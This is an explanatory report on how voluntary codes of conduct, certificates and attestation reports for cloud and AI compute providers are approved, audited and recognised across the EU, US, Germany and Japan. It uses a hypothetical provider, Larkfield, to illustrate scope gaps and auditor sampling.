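# Cross-border recognition of voluntary codes and certifications for cloud and AI compute providers

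## What compute providers do and what codes and certificates say about them

A compute provider is a company that makes data-centre computing power available to others, or to its own AI developers, at a scale that can train or run large models. Most of this business is called cloud computing: customers rent processors, storage and networks over the internet and pay for what they use. Few customers ever see the data centres. To show that they handle data and security properly, providers sign codes of conduct and buy certificates from outside assessors, which customers and governments accept instead of inspecting the providers themselves. Many of these codes and certificates come from national or regional bodies, but the larger providers sell across much of the world.

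### What a compute provider sells

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the usual classification of cloud services. It sorts them by how much of the system the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer gets something close to a bare machine and can install any software on it, including the operating system. With platform as a service, the provider runs the servers and the operating system, and the customer brings its own application. With software as a service, the provider supplies a finished program, such as web-based email, and the customer controls little beyond a few settings. In all three, the provider controls the underlying hardware.

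These layers build on one another. For example, a small company that sells payroll software often rents its infrastructure from a much larger company, and a certificate for that infrastructure does not cover the payroll software. A buyer therefore needs to know which layer a certificate covers to judge how useful the certificate is.

A single service can also span several countries because, under Mell and Grance's definition, the provider pools its machines and assigns them to customers as demand shifts. The customer generally doesn't know exactly where its work is running, though it may be able to choose a country or a data centre. Even when the customer chooses the location, the service can still cross borders, since a file can be stored on a disk in Frankfurt while the engineer who administers the disk works in Ohio.

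AI training, by contrast, tends to be concentrated in one place. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), training a large system required clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of chips, physically located together. Building such a cluster requires a large upfront investment, and large operators run them more cheaply than small ones, so many developers rent instead.

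Some AI developers rent most of their computing hardware, while others own it or belong to a company that does. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which presents a data set from the industry research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of companies with very large fleets of their own. The rented quantities are large. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts OpenAI's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A developer can also use several suppliers and kinds of chip. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips.

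Heim and colleagues define compute providers to include both firms that rent compute to others and firms, such as Meta, that mainly supply themselves. They chose the term over "cloud company" because "cloud" refers to a business model. If the definition left out firms that supply themselves, an AI company could escape a rule by labelling its usage internal. The definition excludes companies that only sell access to ready-made AI models.

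SpaceX is a good test of the definition because it runs its own AI models and also rents computing capacity to a competitor, Anthropic. It absorbed the AI developer xAI, along with xAI's data centres. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* gives the rental price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A rule that sorted the industry into cloud companies and AI companies would have to put SpaceX in both groups. Under the wider definition, it is a compute provider both for the machines it rents out and for those it keeps. Either side can end the Anthropic contract on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could lose this customer well before its next annual audit.

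### The papers, and four questions to ask of them

Anyone reading what providers show their customers needs six terms.

A code of conduct is a written set of rules that companies in a sector choose to sign. An independent organisation, called the monitoring body, checks the signatories and can suspend or exclude them.

A certificate is a statement by an independent assessor that a named service or organisation met stated requirements at a stated time. Each certificate belongs to a certification scheme, and the scheme owner writes the requirements and decides who may assess against them.

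An attestation report contains an auditor's signed opinion on a provider's description of its own controls, along with test results. Customers receive the report rather than a pass mark, so they have to read it to judge the controls.

Accreditation is the formal finding that an assessor is competent to issue certificates of a given kind. It applies only to the assessor, so a provider that calls itself "accredited" because it holds a certificate has confused accreditation with certification.

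Four questions tell these instruments apart.

| | Who writes the rules? | Who checks? | Who relies on the result? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Usually companies in the sector, sometimes with a regulator's approval | The monitoring body | Customers and regulators | Suspension or exclusion from the code |
| Certificate | The scheme owner | An assessor, normally an accredited one | Buyers, and any authority that accepts the scheme | No certificate, or the loss of an existing one |
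| Attestation report | A professional or public body sets criteria; the provider describes its own controls | An auditor | Customers who read the report | An exception or a qualified opinion in the report; the customer decides what to do about it |
| Accreditation | Standards bodies and scheme owners | An accreditation body | Scheme owners, and everyone who relies on the assessor's certificates | The assessor loses its standing to issue certificates of that kind |

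ISO and IEC, the two organisations behind many international technical standards, use "attestation" to mean issuing any statement that someone has demonstrated conformity with requirements, so their draft guide to certification schemes (ISO/IEC, 2025) treats certification and accreditation as different kinds of attestation. Auditors use the word more narrowly, for the signed opinion in the table, and "attestation report" is their term.

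ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) distinguishes checks by who performs them: the provider itself (first party), someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser (second party), or someone independent of both (third party). Only a third party can certify. If a provider hires a consultant to audit it and controls the consultant's work, the audit is still a first-party check. Even an independent assessor has a financial interest in the assessment, according to a set of NIST slides, and the company being assessed commonly pays for it. Accreditation exists partly to address this concern, since it covers impartiality as well as competence. It addresses the concern less well when the assessor also owns the scheme, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary allows. In that case, the first two columns of the table list the same organisation.

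A code can look much like a certificate on paper, but it is mainly a promise about future conduct, while a certificate mainly records what an assessor found. In March 2026, for example, the monitoring body SCOPE Europe checked a Salesforce product against the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, a data-protection code for cloud companies, and issued a numbered document with an expiry date (SCOPE Europe, *Verification of Declaration of Adherence*, 2026). A signatory has promised to keep following the code's rules and remains open to complaints and penalties between the yearly checks. The difference is one of degree, because many certification schemes also include repeat checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance.

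None of these documents is a guarantee. According to the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal assurance. If a certified provider loses a customer's data, the customer's right to get its money back has to come from a contract or a statute. Microsoft's *EU Cloud Code of Conduct*, a page for users of its Azure cloud, also says that Azure's adherence to the code does not make their own organisations compliant with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law. They can cite that adherence as evidence but must still assess their own controls.

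### Three senses of "voluntary"

People in this field call nearly all of these instruments voluntary, and they mean at least three things by it.

A code is voluntary in the plainest sense when a company is free to join it. No law obliges a cloud provider to sign the EU Cloud Code of Conduct. The September 2020 version, the *EU Data Protection Code of Conduct for Cloud Service Providers* (2020), allowed a provider established anywhere in the world to sign and to choose which of its services to put under the code. A company that has signed may therefore have put its storage service under the code but not its AI cluster.

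A code can be voluntary to join but binding once a provider has joined. The same version marked its mandatory provisions with "shall" and "must", and one of them required the provider to write substantially similar protections into its contracts with customers. The provider is therefore bound to its customers as well as to the monitoring body. EU data-protection law requires the monitoring body to act on a breach, and ANSPDCP, the Romanian data protection authority, lists suspension and exclusion among the measures the body can take.

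The third sense concerns buyers. A provider may be commercially unable to skip a certificate that the law doesn't require. The clearest cases are in government purchasing. FedRAMP in the United States, C5 in Germany and ISMAP in Japan are government-run programmes or criteria for cloud security, and a provider that wants public contracts in those countries has strong reason to satisfy them. There is less evidence of such pressure for codes of conduct. A law-firm note on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, predicted that the EU code would become a standard by which customers and others judge providers, but this is a forecast by people who advise on compliance. SCOPE Europe's *Celebrating Achievements and Collaboration in 2025* counts more than 1,750 services under the code, which shows that providers find signing worthwhile but not that any buyer insisted on it.

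Much of the confusion in arguments about voluntary commitments comes from mixing up these senses. A code that providers are free to join can still bind those that do. Providers can also have reason to complain about the burden of a voluntary code, because one that declines to join might lose half its customers.

### Larkfield, an invented provider

Larkfield Compute is a hypothetical compute provider with an American parent and local subsidiaries that run its data centres near Columbus, Frankfurt and Osaka. It rents out bare machines and a managed platform, and it resells a few finished programs that other firms have built on its infrastructure. Its customers include governments in all three countries, a German hospital group, a Japanese insurer and an American retailer. The largest is an AI developer that rents most of the Columbus site for training runs.

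Before they sign, the customers ask for papers:

- The US agency wants a FedRAMP authorisation.
- The German ministry wants an attestation report against the C5 criteria.
- The Japanese ministry looks for Larkfield on the ISMAP register.
- The hospital group, which will store patient records, asks whether the service is under the EU Cloud Code of Conduct.
- The insurer asks for a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.
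- The retailer's auditors expect a SOC 2 report, an attestation report in the format American accountants use.
- The AI developer wants the last two, and also the right to send its own people, because a thief who copied the finished model would have the product of the whole training run. In ISO/IEC's terms that visit is a second-party check.

The requirements differ but overlap heavily. Several of these assessors will ask who can enter the machine hall in Frankfurt, who holds administrator passwords and how quickly staff fix known flaws. Larkfield's employees repeatedly pull the same door logs, for different periods and in different formats, and the company pays each assessor to read them.

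Reusing existing certificates helps, within limits. In the Salesforce case, SCOPE Europe accepted an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as adequate evidence on security but still picked 27 controls (single checkable requirements) for closer scrutiny, 23 of them from the data-protection part of the code. A certificate counts only if it is valid, covers the service in question and reports on matching controls. According to the template that signatories fill in, the EU Cloud Code of Conduct's *Controls Catalogue*, simply noting an ISO or SOC certification will not suffice; they have to cite the relevant sections for each control. All of this happens within one code, with one monitoring body. When the certificate comes from another country, the reader also has to decide whether to trust a foreign assessor and whoever accredited it.

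Some of the duplication is useful, because a second assessor sometimes finds what the first one missed. The German ministry may also care about something the American scheme did not cover, such as whether Larkfield's parent could be ordered to hand over data held in Frankfurt. Larkfield needs to know which of its documents a foreign buyer or regulator can accept as they stand, which need a supplement, and which are no use abroad.

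Every paper on Larkfield's list concerns how it protects data and systems, and none concerns what the AI developer trains at Columbus. The EU code has the same gap. Under it, SCOPE Europe verified Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for building and running autonomous AI agents, but the verification covers only the handling and security of customers' personal data, not how the agents behave. The 2020 version of the code also excluded any service in which customers could not process personal data, so it could not have covered a cluster restricted to training on mathematical proofs, however powerful the resulting model.

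Larkfield's promise could instead be about AI training. It might undertake to verify who is behind any very large training run, to refuse customers that ignore safety rules, or to keep some capacity for universities that could never outbid the AI developer. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers are well placed for the first two tasks, because there are few of them and each typically serves several AI companies. However, they want legal obligations, and whether a voluntary code could achieve the same results is a separate question. They also say that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it, since developers could otherwise move to wherever oversight is lightest. If Larkfield's promise held only in Ohio, for example, the developer could take its next training run to Osaka or to another provider. Heim and colleagues leave the legal side of international adoption largely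 unexplored.

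## How a code of conduct is approved

The German hospital group on Larkfield's list wants to know whether the service is under the EU Cloud Code of Conduct. An industry group drafted that code and a Belgian regulator approved it, yet the hospital can rely on it in Germany. The procedure behind this comes from Articles 40 and 41 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar name but rests on a different law.)

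Under the GDPR, the hospital is a controller because it decides why and how to use the patients' data, and Larkfield is a processor because it handles the data on the hospital's behalf. Article 28 allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and adherence to an approved code can be part of the proof. Any group of companies can publish a code without asking a regulator, but an unapproved code does not have this legal effect. Data-protection authorities also take adherence to an approved code into account when they decide on a fine.

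### From draft to approval

A single company cannot put a code forward, because the code owner must be an association or another body that represents a category of controllers or processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, lists what the code owner must show in its *Guidelines 1/2019 on Codes of Conduct and Monitoring Bodies under Regulation 2016/679* (2019). The code owner must demonstrate that it represents the sector, for example by citing the share of companies behind it. It must also name a monitoring body and describe whom it consulted, including, where feasible, the people whose data are involved.

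The draft must also do more than restate the law, which the EDPB says unsuccessful drafts have regularly failed to do. Larkfield, for example, already has a legal duty to keep patient data secure. A code adds to that duty if it sets a deadline for removing a departing administrator's access, because a monitoring body can test whether the deadline was met.

The EU Cloud Code began in the Cloud Select Industry Group, which brought together cloud providers, customers, public administrations and outside experts. According to SCOPE Europe, the group wrote its version for the data-protection directive that preceded the GDPR and incorporated comments from the European Commission. The group handed the code to a General Assembly of cloud providers and their associations in February 2017, according to the EDPB's *Opinion 16/2021 on the draft decision of the Belgian Supervisory Authority* (2021). After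 an extensive revision to fit the GDPR, the text had reached version 2.11 by December 2020.

A code that covers processing in several member states is transnational, and one national authority leads the review. The code owner proposes that authority and can base the proposal on where most of the processing takes place or where the owner has its headquarters. SCOPE Europe, which submitted the EU Cloud Code, is headquartered in Belgium and therefore chose the Belgian Data Protection Authority (DPA).

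The lead authority first decides whether the submission is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the process ends and the owner has to submit again. Otherwise, the lead asks other national authorities to volunteer as co-reviewers, accepts at most two on a first-come basis, and gives them thirty days to comment. When it intends to approve the code, it sends its draft decision to every authority concerned, and they get another thirty days. For the EU Cloud Code, that meant every data-protection authority in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The EDPB wants code owners to negotiate before they submit, so that the review does not become a series of amendments.

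The lead authority then asks the Board for an opinion, and the Board has eight weeks from the day the file is complete. The lead authority, not the Board, approves the code. It decides whether to keep or change its draft after the opinion, but a further procedure follows if it disagrees with the Board. The Belgian file was complete on 31 March 2021, and the Board adopted a favourable opinion on 19 May. There was no disagreement, and the Belgian DPA's *Decision n° 05/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021) approved the code.

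An approved code cannot operate until its monitoring body is accredited. For a GDPR code, the lead authority grants accreditation itself, and only for that code. Article 41 requires the body to show that it is independent, knows the subject, has procedures for checks and complaints, and has no conflict of interest. SCOPE Europe applied in August 2020, sent a revised application in April 2021, and received accreditation on the day the code was approved. The Belgian DPA's *The BE DPA approves its first European code of conduct* (2021) announced that the code was operational from that day.

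As an optional last step, the Board can send its favourable opinion to the European Commission, which may then give the approved code "general validity within the Union". A code can apply across the EEA without this step, and the EU Cloud Code, approved in Belgium, started work there without waiting for the Commission. In the Board's reading, general validity allows companies outside the GDPR's reach to make binding commitments under the code too, as a legal basis for receiving personal data from Europe. The EU Cloud Code does not serve that purpose, but its members are drafting a Third Country Transfers Module that would.

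### Why a Belgian approval counts in Germany

Suppose a German authority asks the hospital why it trusted Larkfield, and the hospital points to the code. The authority doesn't have to consider whether Belgian standards are as good as German ones, because the Belgian DPA applied the same regulation that binds Germany. Germany also had the chance to comment on the draft, and it has a seat on the Board that gave the opinion.

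National authorities approve a transnational code by dividing the work of applying one set of rules. Recognition between separate legal orders differs because each jurisdiction keeps its own rules and regulators, and one agrees to accept a result that the other produced.

Norway is a useful test of this distinction because it is outside the EU. It could accept the Belgian approval without treating it as a foreign result, because it had already adopted the GDPR through a 2018 decision under the EEA Agreement and its authority was among those concerned with the draft. The situation is different for Larkfield's customers in Osaka. A Japanese regulator that gave weight to the Belgian approval would be accepting a finding made under foreign law, which the GDPR cannot oblige it to do.

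Even within the EEA, cross-border recognition covers only the approval of the code's text. The Belgian DPA wrote in its decision that nobody should interpret the approval as validating the compliance of the code's members. Each national authority also keeps its powers over providers that adhere to the code, so a German authority could accept that the code is sound and still find that Larkfield broke the law.

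### How a service comes under the code

A provider that wants to join declares specific services adherent. For each control in the code's catalogue, it explains its measures to SCOPE Europe and supplies evidence. It may depart from the catalogue's guidance if it can show that its own measure is at least as protective. SCOPE Europe reviews documents, conducts interviews, asks follow-up questions, and can demand independent reports if the answers look inconsistent or false. It does not routinely assess providers on site. The Belgian DPA's *Decision n° 06/2021 of 20 May 2021* (2021), which accredited SCOPE Europe, says it may do so when other measures have failed to end an infringement.

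There are three levels of compliance. All three impose the same rules, and they differ only in the evidence behind the provider's claims:

- At level 1, the provider reviews and documents its own measures, and SCOPE Europe checks that material.
- At level 2, independent certificates or audit reports support part of the claim. SCOPE Europe can refuse this level if they cover too few of the controls.
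- At level 3, independent certificates or reports support every control.

Level 1 is for small providers that are competent but cannot afford outside audits. Level 3 is demanding because, as the Belgian DPA noted in 2021, no certificate or audit report then available covered the whole code. Microsoft reached level 2 for Azure with three ISO/IEC certificates, one on information security and two on privacy.

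Huawei's cloud business shows how a renewal works. Its European arm, Sparkoo Technologies Ireland, declared about a hundred services, from bare-metal servers to an AI platform called ModelArts. As it had for Salesforce, SCOPE Europe accepted an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as evidence on security and picked some controls for closer scrutiny. This time it picked 51, including 45 from the data-protection part of the code. In March 2026 it verified the services at level 2 for one year.

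SCOPE Europe repeats its checks at least once a year, each time on a sample of controls, so that it covers the whole catalogue over several years. A complaint, a press report or a major change to a service can trigger an extra review. EU Cloud CoC (2025), the code's own news page, explains that adherent services may also show the code's mark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Buyers who use the registry to look into a service's security can therefore find the data-protection check there too.

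The number of adherent services had passed 1,700 by May 2025, according to EU Cloud CoC (2025), and was more than 1,750 at the end of the year. A provider with many services can declare dozens at once, as Sparkoo did, so the count is a poor measure of how many companies have joined.

### The CISPE code for infrastructure

On the day it backed the EU Cloud Code, the EDPB also adopted *Opinion 17/2021 on the draft decision of the French Supervisory Authority* (2021), which concerns a second cloud code. The trade association Cloud Infrastructure Service Providers Europe (CISPE) had submitted this code through the French authority, the CNIL. Digital Policy Alert's *CNIL approves of CISPE code of conduct for IaaS* dates the final approval to 3 June 2021.

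Both codes specify what Article 28 requires of processors, and SCL's *EDPB holds 49th plenary session* (2021) notes that neither is meant for international data transfers. The CISPE code covers only infrastructure as a service, while the EU Cloud Code also covers platforms and finished software. Larkfield could therefore bring its bare machines under either code, but its managed platform only under the EU Cloud Code.

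The CISPE code requires participating providers to offer customers services that process data entirely within the EEA, according to MSP Channel's *European regulators green light pioneering GDPR compliance code for cloud infrastructure*. The GDPR does not require this. Customers that want their data kept in Europe still have to choose one of these services, and the CISPE label alone doesn't show where their data are. The code also bars providers from using customer data for marketing or advertising.

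The codes also differ in who monitors them. SCOPE Europe is the only monitor for the EU Cloud Code, while the CISPE code has several external auditors, each accredited by a data-protection authority.

### A code that its members write and fund

A code of conduct, by definition, has an independent monitoring body. The independence of SCOPE Europe, which monitors the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, is open to question because the code's members pay for the monitoring. They pay a recurring basic fee and separate charges for particular checks. The code's home page lists Alibaba Cloud, Google Cloud, IBM, Oracle and SAP among its members and supporters.

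According to the EDPB's opinion, SCOPE Europe is both the code's owner and its monitoring body. Its main shareholder is a German association called Selbstregulierung Informationswirtschaft, roughly "self-regulation of the information economy".

For the EDPB, a monitoring body's independence depends on who can influence its findings. The EDPB's guidelines let a code owner run the monitoring body as an internal department if the department has its own staff and management and takes no instructions. The Belgian DPA looked for such safeguards before it accredited SCOPE Europe. Code members may not hold shares in the company. They pay fees from a common price list, partly in advance, and notice periods stop them from threatening to leave at once. Staff may reject decisions that would improperly influence the monitoring, and anyone who used to work for a code member must wait three years before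 assessing that member.

By this test, the EU Cloud Code is still a code of conduct, even though its members pay for the monitoring. It would fail the test if they could withdraw or suspend the monitoring body without the authority's agreement, which the EDPB gives as an example of a breach of Article 41.

### A provider that declares only some of its services

Providers choose which services to put under the EU Cloud Code, and the EDPB accepts this. Larkfield might declare its Frankfurt storage but not the bare machines it rents for AI work. Within the storage service, it must meet every control at all times. But a salesperson who told a customer of the bare machines that "Larkfield has signed the code" would mislead that customer. To guard against this, the code requires providers to show its compliance mark together with a verification number and, where technically possible, a link to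 the public register. The hospital can then look up what SCOPE Europe verified.

Shared equipment makes the boundary harder to draw. If the storage disks and the AI machines are in the same hall, the same entry controls protect both. But Larkfield has promised the AI customer nothing under the code, so it could later move the AI machines to a less secure building without breaking the code.

The list of services can also change between checks. In the Sparkoo renewal, SCOPE Europe asked the company to compare the new list with the previous year's and explain why it had dropped any services. Sparkoo also had to confirm that any added services ran under the same technical, organisational and contractual framework as the rest. This confirmation is weaker evidence than a fresh check of each service, although later samples may include the new ones.

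A provider with a partial declaration adheres to the code only for the services it names. If a code on AI training allowed the same choice, providers could sign it and leave out their largest cluster.

### Co-regulation and capture

The EDPB describes codes as a degree of co-regulation, in which an industry writes detailed rules and a public authority approves them and oversees the monitoring. The case for this is that the GDPR has to state many duties in general terms because it applies to hospitals and shops as well as cloud providers. Cloud companies know their own systems and can turn those duties into testable rules. The authority can refuse a weak draft, and approving a good one reduces its need to give each company detailed guidance. CIPL (2019), a data-privacy policy centre, went further and argued that codes hold companies to more than the legal minimum and that regulators should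 reward companies for this.

The EU Cloud Code supports the claim about testable rules more than it supports CIPL's claim. It goes beyond the law in places. For instance, every adherent provider must have a data-protection contact, even if the GDPR does not require it to appoint a data protection officer. But the code mostly spells out duties that Article 28 already imposes, and the Belgian decision calls it a "baseline". It has not changed quickly either. SCOPE Europe's verification of Sparkoo in March 2026 still used the December 2020 version, and any new rule has to go back to the authorities for approval. Companies have made limited use of the GDPR's codes in general. EU Cloud CoC (2026) reported that panellists at a privacy conference marking the EU Cloud Code's fifth anniversary called codes and certification valuable but underused.

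Critics of co-regulation worry about capture, in which the overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Members who write the rules can choose ones they already meet, and the Belgian DPA found that the code contains "good practices currently followed by the sector". The monitor, SCOPE Europe, earns more when services join and stay, and an infrastructure provider that finds it too strict could move to the CISPE code. This gives SCOPE Europe a reason to be lenient even without pressure from members.

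Defenders can answer that the members lose control once they submit the draft. The Belgian DPA could have refused the text, and because other authorities are also involved, a code owner gains less by picking a friendly regulator. Customers, competitors and the people whose data are affected can all complain, anonymously if they wish, and nobody who assessed a service may handle a complaint about it. SCOPE Europe also reports to the Belgian DPA every year and can lose its accreditation.

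These safeguards are convincing against a single member that wants a favour, but weaker against an interest that all members share, such as keeping the checks cheap, because a common price list doesn't change who pays. The authority also has a reason not to withdraw accreditation. The EDPB warns that a code may have to stop if its only monitoring body loses accreditation, which would hurt members that had done nothing wrong. The CISPE code is less exposed to this problem because it has several monitoring bodies, but if providers can choose among them, those bodies have to compete for the business of the companies they check.

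SCOPE Europe's record as monitor is better evidence of whether capture has occurred than the design of the safeguards, which cannot settle the question. The relevant measures are how often it turns a service away, how many complaints it upholds, and how often an authority later finds a breach in a service it had verified.

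## How a provider is certified and what the certificate covers

The Japanese insurer on Larkfield's list wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The standard sets requirements for an information-security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. The organisation chooses many of the safeguards itself, so the auditors will spend much of their time on how Larkfield decides which risks matter and whether its staff carry out those decisions.

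### One certificate from application to expiry

Larkfield first chooses the scope, meaning the sites, units and activities that the certificate will cover. Suppose it picks the bare-machine service at Columbus, Frankfurt and Osaka and leaves out its managed platform. If the insurer plans to run its claims software on that platform, the certificate is of little use.

Next, Larkfield assesses its risks and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company applies and gives a reason for leaving out any control in the standard's annex. According to CQI's *Updated ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024 giving confidence in certification*, auditors consider how the statement relates to the company's decisions about risk. For example, if Larkfield has named the theft of old disks as a serious risk, it will struggle to justify leaving out the control on destroying them.

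Cloud providers often add controls from ISO/IEC 27017 and ISO/IEC 27018. ISO/IEC 27017 contains security controls for cloud services, and DIN's *ISO/IEC 27017* (2026) lists a July 2026 edition. ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data that a public-cloud provider processes for its customers. Neither standard describes a management system, so assessors usually audit them together with ISO/IEC 27001.

The audit follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for assessors of management systems. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an accreditation body, describes the steps. In stage 1, the auditors read Larkfield's documents and judge whether it is ready for the main audit. In stage 2, they visit the sites and check whether the system works in practice by interviewing staff, watching them work and reading records.

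The auditors cannot read every record, so they take samples. Suppose Larkfield made 4,000 changes to access rights during the year and got 2% of them wrong. If the auditors pull 40 at random, there is roughly a 44% chance that all 40 are correct. They can also sample sites if the sites do the same work, so they might visit Columbus and Osaka this year and skip Frankfurt. Every audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling.

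When the auditors find that Larkfield has missed a requirement, they record a nonconformity and the evidence for it. For example, they might find that two administrators who left the Osaka site in spring still have working passwords. The auditors are not allowed to suggest the cause or the solution, because they would then be judging their own advice at the next audit. Larkfield has to find the cause and propose a correction. It must fix a major nonconformity before it can get the certificate, but a minor one requires only an acceptable plan. If the assessor cannot confirm the major fixes within six months of the end of stage 2, the assessor has to repeat that stage.

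Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate, which normally runs for three years. The assessor returns for a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and must do the first within twelve months of the decision. In the third year, Larkfield needs a recertification audit before the certificate expires.

### Who checks the assessor

The insurer has probably never heard of the firm that audited Larkfield, so it relies on the accreditation body that approved the firm. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* argues that without common rules on competence, companies could get very different results depending on who audited them.

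For information security, the accreditation body applies ISO/IEC 17021-1 and a supplement, ISO/IEC 27006-1, which ISO (2024) describes as a standard for both the assessors and the bodies that accredit them. A form from India's accreditation board, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), shows part of the examination. It is for assessors of AI management systems, but much of it reproduces ISO/IEC 17021-1. For each clause, the assessor names the internal document that meets it, and NABCB's team marks whether the document complies. The assessor may not sell its clients advice on management systems or perform their internal audits. If one of its staff has advised a client, the recognised safeguard is to keep that person off the client's audits for two years.

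If the accreditation body has approved a careless assessor, Larkfield's certificate will look the same as one from a careful assessor. Some assessors issue certificates without any accreditation, so a buyer should check that the certificate names an accreditation body. Accreditation bodies review one another under international agreements.

### Attestation reports: SOC 2 and C5

The American retailer's auditors expect a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an accountant tests Larkfield's controls against criteria set by the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. The report gives the test results in detail that a certificate is usually too short to include. A reader might learn, for example, that three of forty departed employees kept their access for too long, and decide that this is tolerable for stock records but not for payment data.

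Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) writes the criteria for C5, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue, and lets providers choose an accountant or another auditor to report on their compliance. According to *BSI C5 explained*, by the German cloud provider centron, C5 has no seal or expiry date, so what counts is having a current report.

Both kinds of report can be Type 1 or Type 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period of time, as BDO's *BSI C5* explains for C5. A provider needs at least six months of evidence for a Type 2 report on C5, according to 27kay's *C5 Cloud Security Attestation*.

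Whether a provider has a Type 1 or a Type 2 report can decide whether it may take on a customer. Rödl & Partner (2025), an audit and law firm, reports that German law has required a Type 2 report in healthcare since July 2025. The hospital group that asked Larkfield about the EU Cloud Code therefore needs this report as well. A Type 1 report, such as the one centron received on 12 June 2026, would not be enough. centron's *BSI C5 Attestation Type 1* (2026) clearly identifies the type of report, the service, the audit firm and the edition of the criteria.

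The centron report also used the 2020 edition of C5, although BSI had already published C5:2026 that spring. The new edition has 168 criteria instead of 121 and applies to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. The edition aligns with a draft of the planned EU cloud scheme, EUCS. Among other things, it requires providers to disclose where customer data are and which country's law governs the providers and their parent companies, according to heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more*. Larkfield's German ministry will have to find this information in the report and decide whether an American parent is acceptable.

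### Government programmes: FedRAMP and ISMAP

The US agency on Larkfield's list wants FedRAMP approval, which was called an authorisation until this year. The programme's Consolidated Rules for 2026 call it a certification to avoid confusion with an Authorization to Operate, an agency's own approval, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The agency can use the certification as evidence, but it still has to make its own decision.

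Larkfield has less freedom over scope under FedRAMP than under ISO/IEC 27001. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require the assessment to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. If an administrator in Osaka can reach the servers that hold the agency's files, Larkfield must include that administrator's access in the assessment.

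FedRAMP has four classes of certification. Classes B, C and D replace the old Low, Moderate and High levels, and Class A is a new starting point for providers that intend to move up. Under the certification rules of FedRAMP (2026), a provider can use a SOC 2 Type II report from the past twelve months as the basis for Class A. Larkfield could reuse the report it bought for the retailer, but it would still have to explain how it meets FedRAMP's additional rules, because just writing "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful", according to the rules.

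FedRAMP is also replacing its older process, Rev5, with 20x. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027 and gives 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. Existing Rev5 approvals are due to end by 31 December 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

Japan began ISMAP in 2020 because each agency had been checking cloud services for itself, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Introduction to ISMAP*. Now an approved audit firm assesses a service against common standards, and the service goes on a list before agencies buy it. Hamamoto's *ISMAP Explained* counted 77 listed services in June 2025. A lighter version, ISMAP-LIU, covers finished software for low-impact uses.

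Providers that already have an ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report often have considerable difficulty with their first ISMAP assessment, according to EY's *Information system Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP)*. The provider must present an improvement plan for every problem the assessor finds. EY, an audit firm and registered ISMAP assessor, also sells help with preparation, so it has some interest in emphasising the difficulty.

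| | Requirements | Assessor | Period covered | Public visibility | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A management system, with controls that the provider selects and justifies | An assessor, normally accredited | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits | Providers often publish the certificate but not the audit report | None by itself; a contract or law can require it |
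| SOC 2 report | AICPA criteria, tested against the provider's own description | An accountant | A date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2) | Usually for customers under a confidentiality agreement | None by itself |
| C5 report | BSI's criteria | An accountant or other auditor | A date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2) | Usually for customers; the provider may announce the result | Type 2 mandatory in German healthcare |
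| FedRAMP certification | FedRAMP's rules and security measures for the class | A FedRAMP-recognised assessor; optional for Class A | Ongoing, with three-monthly reports | Basic details are public; agencies get the full package | Supports an agency's decision but does not replace it |
| ISMAP registration | The Japanese government's common standards | A registered audit firm | A set assessment period | Public list of services | Qualifies the service for government procurement |

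### A GPU cluster that opens after the audit

Suppose the auditors finish at Columbus in March. In August, Larkfield opens a cluster of several thousand GPUs, the chips widely used for AI training, in a new building on the same site.

Whether the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the cluster depends on the wording of its scope. If the scope lists only the old building, the certificate doesn't cover the cluster until the assessor agrees to extend the scope. IAF (2024), the international association of accreditation bodies, notes that the revised rules for assessors specify audit time for such extensions. If the scope is "bare-machine services at Columbus", the cluster is covered from opening day, even though no auditor has been inside. The next surveillance audit could be months away and may sample something else. Larkfield could truthfully call its bare-machine service certified, but it couldn't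 claim that anyone had examined the new cluster.

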